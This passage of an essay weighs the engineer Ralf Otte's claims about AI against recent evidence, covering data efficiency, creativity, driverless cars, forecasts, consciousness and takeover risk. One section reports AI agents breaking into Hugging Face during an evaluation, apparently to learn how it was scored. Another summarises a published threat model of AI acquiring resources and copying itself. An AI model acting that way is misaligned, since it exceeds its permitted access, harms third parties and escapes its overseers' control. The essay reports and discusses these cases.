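The women did better on each day but worse overall, because most of them had the strict examiner. A program given only the bottom row would learn that women are worse drivers, and so might a person. One can avoid this mistake by finding out about the examiners or running an experiment, such as assigning candidates to examiners at random. Software can help with both, so "never causal" is true of learning from a fixed table but not of everything software AI can do.

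### How much data people and machines need

In Jena, Otte said that people need up to 1,000 times fewer examples than deep learning systems to do equally well, and called this the "small data paradox". He gave two comparisons:

| Task | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Telling cats from dogs | About 3 to 5 examples | About 3,000 to 5,000 examples |
| Driving a car | At most 1,000 km | More than 1 million km, and still not autonomous |

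The figures for AI are plausible for a network that starts with random weights, but the person in the comparison doesn't start from nothing. A child who learns "cat" from four examples has already spent a year or more looking at things. A learner driver has had at least sixteen years of practice judging distances and guessing what other people will do.

A fairer comparison is with a model that also has earlier training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI put examples of a task, usually between 10 and 100, into GPT-3's prompt. The model could then do many of the tasks without any change to its weights. Similarly, a chatbot given two friendly hotel reviews labelled "blick" and two angry ones labelled "dax" will almost certainly label a fifth correctly, though it has never seen these labels used this way. So Otte's figures don't apply to a model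 that has finished its training.

But that training takes an enormous amount of text, and Otte's factor of 1,000 is too small. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on less text, estimate that a child comes across fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen. The difference is a factor of more than 100,000.

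Children also learn by seeing, but vision can't explain the whole data gap between them and language models. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 70 trillion bytes through each eye, roughly the size of Llama 3's training text. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk.

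Otte is right that people learn language from far less text than language models do, and nobody fully understands why. He thinks the brain has a second data store in consciousness. Evolution is a more ordinary explanation, since it had hundreds of millions of years to shape how brains learn. Children can also choose what to look at and ask questions when they are confused.

### Conversation and invention

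Otte's Jena list of things at which AI was "dumber" than people included creativity, inventions, small talk and films. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested conversation in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges chatted by text with a person and a language model at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, the judges chose it as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the real people. Without these instructions, they chose it only 36 percent of the time. Many judges relied on small talk, one of the weaknesses Otte had listed, to make their decision.

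The claim about small talk no longer holds as a description of performance, though a five-minute chat isn't a friendship. The same is true of the claim about films, since current chatbots can compare two directors or argue about an ending.

His claim about creativity is harder to test because he sets a high standard. In *Maschinenbewusstsein*, he describes music by the computer Iamus that listeners couldn't tell apart from human compositions, but calls it "pseudo-creativity" because the computer only combined musical sequences it had been given. He writes that real creativity means entering completely new territory. Speaking as an engineer, he adds that AI had produced almost no correct results beyond combinations of what people already knew.

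Mathematics is a good place to look for such results because people can check them. Aaronson (November 2026), in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The problem, which had been open since the late 1970s, concerns two ways of calculating a single number from a square table of numbers. For a table with the rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are:

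- determinant: *ad* − *bc*
- permanent: *ad* + *bc*

The determinant and the permanent differ only in plus and minus signs, even for larger tables. Calculating either from its definition for a table with 20 rows and 20 columns requires adding or subtracting about 2.4 quintillion products. A shortcut for the determinant needs only several thousand steps. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

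Aaronson adds that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. In "VP ≠ VNP", the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (November 2026) called the result the year's most important in his field so far.

Nobody had solved this problem before, so the models couldn't have found the solution in their training text. The proofs build on known mathematics, which Otte could raise as an objection, but so does almost everything that human mathematicians prove. If that rules out creativity, very few people have ever been creative. Whether or not the models understood what they were doing, they produced a correct result that people had failed to find for more than four decades. The claim that AI is worse than people at creativity and invention was reasonable in 2023, but it is now false for at least some of the hardest intellectual work.

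The proofs don't affect Gödel's theorem. VP ≠ VNP turned out to be provable in a formal system, but other truths will still have no proof in that system, however good AI becomes. The proofs also don't solve the problem of induction, because mathematical proof is deductive and doesn't have to generalise from examples.

### Driverless cars

Otte made his boldest prediction about driving. In the 2020 podcast, he said he had written a study for a large carmaker and told the company that its cars drove "completely blind". He said it would never achieve fully autonomous driving with this technology because the cars couldn't look outside. In 2021 he wrote in *Maschinenbewusstsein* that software AI would never drive fully autonomously, and that even in ten years no production car would find its own way through unknown terrain. He was more cautious in the Dummies book of the same year, where he called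 his doubts a personal opinion. By 2025, his claim in Physik Journal was that *worldwide* autonomous driving would never become a reality.

Adding "worldwide" makes the prediction much easier to defend. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reported in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It had completed over 20 million rides in total. The Chinese company Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Both companies' cars use cameras, other sensors and digital computers, the technology Otte was talking about.

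Engineers distinguish between level 4 autonomy, where a car needs no driver within a certain area or under certain conditions, and level 5, where it can drive anywhere a person could. Waymo's taxis are at level 4, so they refute what Otte said in 2020 if he meant level 4, but not if he meant level 5.

The driverless cars in San Francisco do count against Otte's argument that a digital car can't drive by itself because it can't really see, though. Driving on a busy street in San Francisco takes as much seeing as driving on a street in Ulm. If cars can do it without conscious sight, then driving doesn't require conscious sight, and the remaining obstacles must be something else, such as rare situations, missing maps, snow or cost.

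Otte's worry about extrapolation is most convincing in rare situations. In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights in a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. According to Waymo, its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and the power cut caused too many requests at once. Human drivers also found the junctions difficult, but most kept moving.

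Europe has been slower than America to get autonomous vehicles on the road. Reinhard Stolle, deputy director of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, discussed the delay with Hengl in *Bringing the best technology safely into the vehicle*. He admitted there was some truth in the idea that the vehicles had got stuck on their way to European roads, but he found it too negative and pointed to visible progress. Otte's forecast about production cars in unknown terrain runs until 2031.

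## Strong AI, danger and the German debate

Otte's forecasts for machines in general reach much further ahead than his forecast for cars. In the 2020 podcast that Wendland and colleagues transcribed, he guessed that a machine equal to people was two or three hundred years away, if anyone could ever build one, and said he was glad. The publisher Campus went further in its 2021 announcement of *Maschinenbewusstsein*, writing that AI on digital computers would never match people's general intelligence. In Jena in 2023, Otte said that any singularity, a point at which AI improves itself too fast for people to follow, was far off.

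According to the Campus text, which is not in Otte's own words, today's AI can in principle reach only the first two of his five levels of intelligence. Two years later, Otte placed AI at level three. Either the publisher had simplified his view, or AI was not limited in principle to the first two levels.

### Consciousness and performance

No test of ability could refute Otte's claim about consciousness, feelings and will, but some forecasters expect his claim about general intelligence to be proved wrong soon.

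In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast saw only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. They now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

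Their main evidence is an estimate that the evaluator METR had published five days earlier in its "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026". METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the company's research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

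A forecast that moved this far in one update could also move back, but even if it is off by twenty years, "never" would still be false.

In the podcast, Otte argued that progress should be slow because the problems are exponentially complicated, which he said people forget when they claim that everything in technology grows exponentially. METR's estimate counts against him so far, because the progress it measures already reflects the problems getting harder.

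Otte's forecast is easier to defend for tasks that are not "well-specified". A task is well specified if someone can state in advance what counts as success, for example that a program passes certain tests. Otte has long accepted that AI does well when people can put a problem into mathematical form. His doubts are about other problems, which might include deciding what a company should build or what a dying patient would have wanted. If AI's progress doesn't carry over to such work, part of his forecast will still hold.

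### What Otte fears instead

According to Campus, Otte considers the fear that machines will dethrone humans completely unfounded, because people who hold it confuse simulated intelligence with real intelligence. He worries more about what people do with AI. In 2020 his examples were face recognition, credit checks and software meant to predict crimes. In Jena he predicted large gains in efficiency but also excessive surveillance and a society run like a factory.

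He also said there that naive belief in infallible software is dangerous. Albrecht (2023) described this danger for ChatGPT in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*, a background paper for the German parliament. People tend to accept a machine's results uncritically, and fluent prose without references makes errors hard to spot.

At a press briefing in March 2023, two experts disagreed about how serious the problem would be. The Science Media Center published the transcript as *Sprachmodelle, Robotik, Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion* (2023). Hinrich Schütze, a computational linguist in Munich, said that people aren't used to someone who sounds completely certain and is completely wrong. The social psychologist Nicole Krämer was less worried, saying that people are good at searching for information, that many distrust algorithms and that the media had already reported ChatGPT's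 mistakes. Three months later, a judge in New York fined two lawyers who, apparently unaware of such warnings, had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Otte's rule that algorithms must not decide about prison or operations is relevant to some American courts, which already use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica journalists found that, among defendants who had not reoffended, the program COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. But judges make mistakes too, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an algorithm for bail decisions in New York could reduce the number of people in jail by up to 42 percent without any increase in crime. Courts that followed Otte's rule would lose that benefit unless they used the software only to advise judges.

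His most dramatic warning is about joining machines to human cells, which, according to Campus, he thinks would be the greatest disaster AI researchers could ever inflict on society. This fits his theory, because if feelings and a will require biology, software can't acquire them, but a machine with living nerve cells might. Such hybrids already exist on a small scale. In 2022, researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs and their colleagues reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons in a dish had got better at the video game Pong.

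### Public decisions about where to use AI

Otte proposes that the public decide where companies and governments may use AI. He said in the podcast that most people can't debate algorithms but can and must have a say in what AI is used for. They might allow a conscious machine in a car or in a robot that helps old people, but forbid it in a combat robot. Wendland showed him a pyramid from the German government's Data Ethics Commission, with harmless uses at the bottom and uses the state should ban at the top, and Otte approved of it. When Wendland asked what Europe should do if other countries allowed what it had banned, Otte said it should keep its own rules and talk to those countries, but not act as the world's policeman.

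The European Union's AI Act of 2024 works partly this way. For example, it bans software that uses only a person's profile to predict whether they will commit a crime. But a language model has no fixed purpose, since the same model can write a birthday poem, a court judgment or malicious code. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models.

Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, the new managing director of the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, called on tech bosses to open up the black box of AI, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Managerin an Techbosse* (2026). Outside inspectors could find risks that rules about how AI is used would not cover.

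### Does danger require consciousness?

When Wendland asked how dangerous a machine with traces of consciousness would be, Otte said nothing would change, because the purpose is what matters. So even he doesn't think danger depends on consciousness. He assumes that a person chooses the harmful purpose, but software can also do harm that nobody chose.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

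Otte could object to the word "motive", since on his view the agents wanted nothing. But a chess program can find winning moves without wanting to win. An agent with a goal in this limited sense can do damage if it also has enough skill and access to other computers. A public decision about permitted uses wouldn't have helped much here, because the break-in happened during a test.

### Meaning

Many German researchers agree with Otte that language models don't understand what they write, but for different reasons. Müller and Fürstenberg (2023), in *Der Sprachgebrauchsautomat*, start from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. They argue that GPT is a model of this use. It calculates what people would probably say next without knowing what it is saying, and the meaning arises only in its users.

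Müller and Fürstenberg's best example is an old puzzle. A man has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but his boat has room for only one of them. He can't leave the wolf with the goat or the goat with the cabbage, because one would eat the other, so he has to take the goat first. When the wolf was replaced by a cow, the right first move was to take the cabbage, because both animals would eat it. GPT still took the goat first, to save it from the cow, and left the cow with the cabbage. Müller and Fürstenberg concluded that GPT has no mental model of the world and, given its architecture, can't have one.

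The mistake was real, but "can't" was too strong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in which Anthropic researchers swapped Texas for California, has the same basic architecture, and current models usually notice the cow. There is also a tension in the argument, because if meaning is use, a machine that models use very well should have grasped at least part of the meaning. Müller and Fürstenberg could reply that Wittgenstein's "use" includes what people do with words, such as fetching a slab when a builder calls for one, and that a model trained only on text has never done this.

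Schütze thought connecting words to images could help. He called predicting the next word "AI complete", meaning that a system that could do it could do almost anything in AI, but he doubted that text alone could teach a model everything. At the same briefing, the Berlin roboticist Marc Toussaint described PaLM-E, a model that takes in words, camera images and data about a robot's position together. It can work out, for instance, whether the robot can reach an object. Otte would say that the images are only more numbers. That may matter for whether the robot sees anything, but the robot can still connect the word "cup" to the right cup.

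### Ability

Schütze's doubts about what language models can do were closer to Otte's. He said that the models do brilliantly when their training data contain enough similar cases, which resembles Otte's point about extrapolation. He also said that they invent facts, can't judge their own certainty and can't explain their decisions, and that more data and bigger models wouldn't solve these problems. He overstated their inability to judge certainty. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published nine days earlier, showed that before its final training the model's probabilities for answers to test questions closely matched how often those answers were right, though the final training made the match worse.

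A study led by Iryna Gurevych of TU Darmstadt and Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath examined "emergent abilities", which small models lack and which seem to appear suddenly in larger ones. The researchers suspected that many of these were in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. They tested models of different sizes on 22 tasks, with and without examples, and compared models trained to follow instructions with models that weren't. Earlier work had reported sudden jumps in performance on 14 of the tasks. Without examples or instruction training, only two still showed a jump, and they tested grammar and factual recall, not reasoning.

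TU Darmstadt's press release *Doch (noch) kein selbstständiges, komplexes Denken* (2024) reported that there was no evidence that the models were developing complex thinking. Gurevych added that AI could still be a threat and recommended more research on risks such as fake news.

The study was a good test of whether reasoning appears simply because a model gets bigger, but it couldn't show what other kinds of training would do. A month after the press release, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by trial and error to reason through problems step by step. AI has since even proved VP ≠ VNP. Gurevych's advice not to rely on a model to carry out complex tasks without help was sensible in 2024, but AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Her prediction that models would go on producing plausible but false answers has held up better.

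Frank Jäkel, a cognitive scientist at the same university, published *Die intelligente Täuschung* ("The intelligent deception") in August 2025. According to the summary on TU Darmstadt's *Books* page, he argues that we are too quick to attribute human intelligence to machines and therefore miss AI's real opportunities and risks. Otte would agree, but the warning applies to him as well. People overestimate a chatbot when they take a good conversation as proof of a mind, but they will also underestimate it if they assume that it needs a mind to be capable.

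### Consciousness

In *ChatGPT*, a blog post for the Lamarr Institute, the computer scientist Christian Bauckhage described trying to get ChatGPT to reveal a sense of self, which it kept denying it had. He suspected that OpenAI had made it answer this way, and he admitted that the conversation didn't show whether ChatGPT was conscious. He was still convinced that it wasn't, because a system trained on so much human text will naturally sound human. He left open at what point consciousness might emerge. Otte, by contrast, rules it out for digital computers, though he made an exception for ChatGPT in 2024.

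Wendland is more cautious than either of them. In a January 2026 interview for heise online's *Missing Link*, he said that nothing currently suggests consciousness could arise in today's digital technology. But he thought it would be scientifically bold to rule out consciousness in non-living matter, because we understand too little about it. Otte is just as open to consciousness in other hardware, so they differ only over whether anyone knows enough to rule out digital computers permanently.

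Wendland also described two possible mistakes about machine consciousness. People might build a conscious machine without noticing, or they might pass laws to protect machines that feel nothing. Otte's theory would keep him from making the second mistake, but if he is wrong about software, it makes the first more likely.

In "Artificial Suffering" (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because conscious machines might suffer in huge numbers. The ban would cover research like Otte's. Otte could reply that his machine would only perceive, and Metzinger agrees that suffering takes more than consciousness, including a sense of self and negative feelings. But Otte can't measure consciousness directly, so he would struggle to prove that his machine only perceived.

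Others share Otte's view that software isn't enough. In Wendland's podcast series, the title of the neuroscientist Christof Koch's episode describes consciousness as a causal force and not a clever programming hack. The title of the psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs's episode, "Without life, no consciousness", goes further than Otte, who thinks lifeless hardware might perceive. Otte differs from them in proposing waves with energy that no instrument can measure.

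### Could AI take over?

The computer scientist Andreas Polze of the Hasso Plattner Institute said in July 2026 that AI won't take over the world, in a Walsroder Zeitung interview headlined *Potsdamer HPI-Professor ist sich sicher*. He said that this was his third "AI summer" and that a winter had followed each of the others. That history is a good reason to distrust grand promises, but it isn't evidence that people can control very capable systems. In the same interview, he said that his institute's founding vision of generating program code from descriptions was just becoming reality.

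Katharina Zweig, a computer scientist in Kaiserslautern, also rejects the fear that AI will kill us. According to TUM Campus Heilbronn's *Humans Still Call the Shots*, she argued that machines lack intelligence comparable to ours and can't adapt to changing situations. Her argument depends on what machines can't do, so it becomes less reassuring as AI improves.

The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg is closer to Otte. In September 2026, Humanistischer Pressedienst published an interview with him titled *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* ("Present AI is only a dangerous toy in human hands"). He thinks machines can't become truly autonomous without roots in a real and social environment. Like Otte, he thinks the danger comes from the people who use AI.

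Other German researchers are more worried about the systems themselves. Daniel Sonntag of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence defends "weak AI" as positive. But he told Elena Müller, in *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards*, that society's safeguards and oversight aren't keeping up with highly capable systems.

Frank Hutter, a machine learning professor in Freiburg, takes the possibility of a takeover seriously. He co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in 2024, with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They warn that people could permanently lose control of autonomous AI. Developers might accidentally give a system harmful goals, and it could then win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself to other computers. The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious, so Otte can't answer it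 by saying that software has no will.

### Questions to Otte himself

These researchers were mostly responding to ChatGPT or to the AI industry, not to Otte, and a detailed published reply to his case against language models is hard to find. In the 2020 podcast, however, Hyeongjoo Kim, a philosopher in Seoul, asked him directly what he meant by "mind", since a machine could easily have one if the word only meant the ability to calculate. Otte said it meant more than calculating, thinking and learning, but he had no exhaustive answer.

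Wendland pressed Otte on his claim that people look out at the world while computers can't. Otte had first said that the brain projects its images outwards, and later that it projects nothing. Wendland called this a conceptual trap. Otte conceded that he still tells conference audiences that we look out of our heads, although strictly speaking this is wrong.

He also said he couldn't claim to be right. He wanted to build a machine a thousand times better than today's, because the philosophers wouldn't listen until then.
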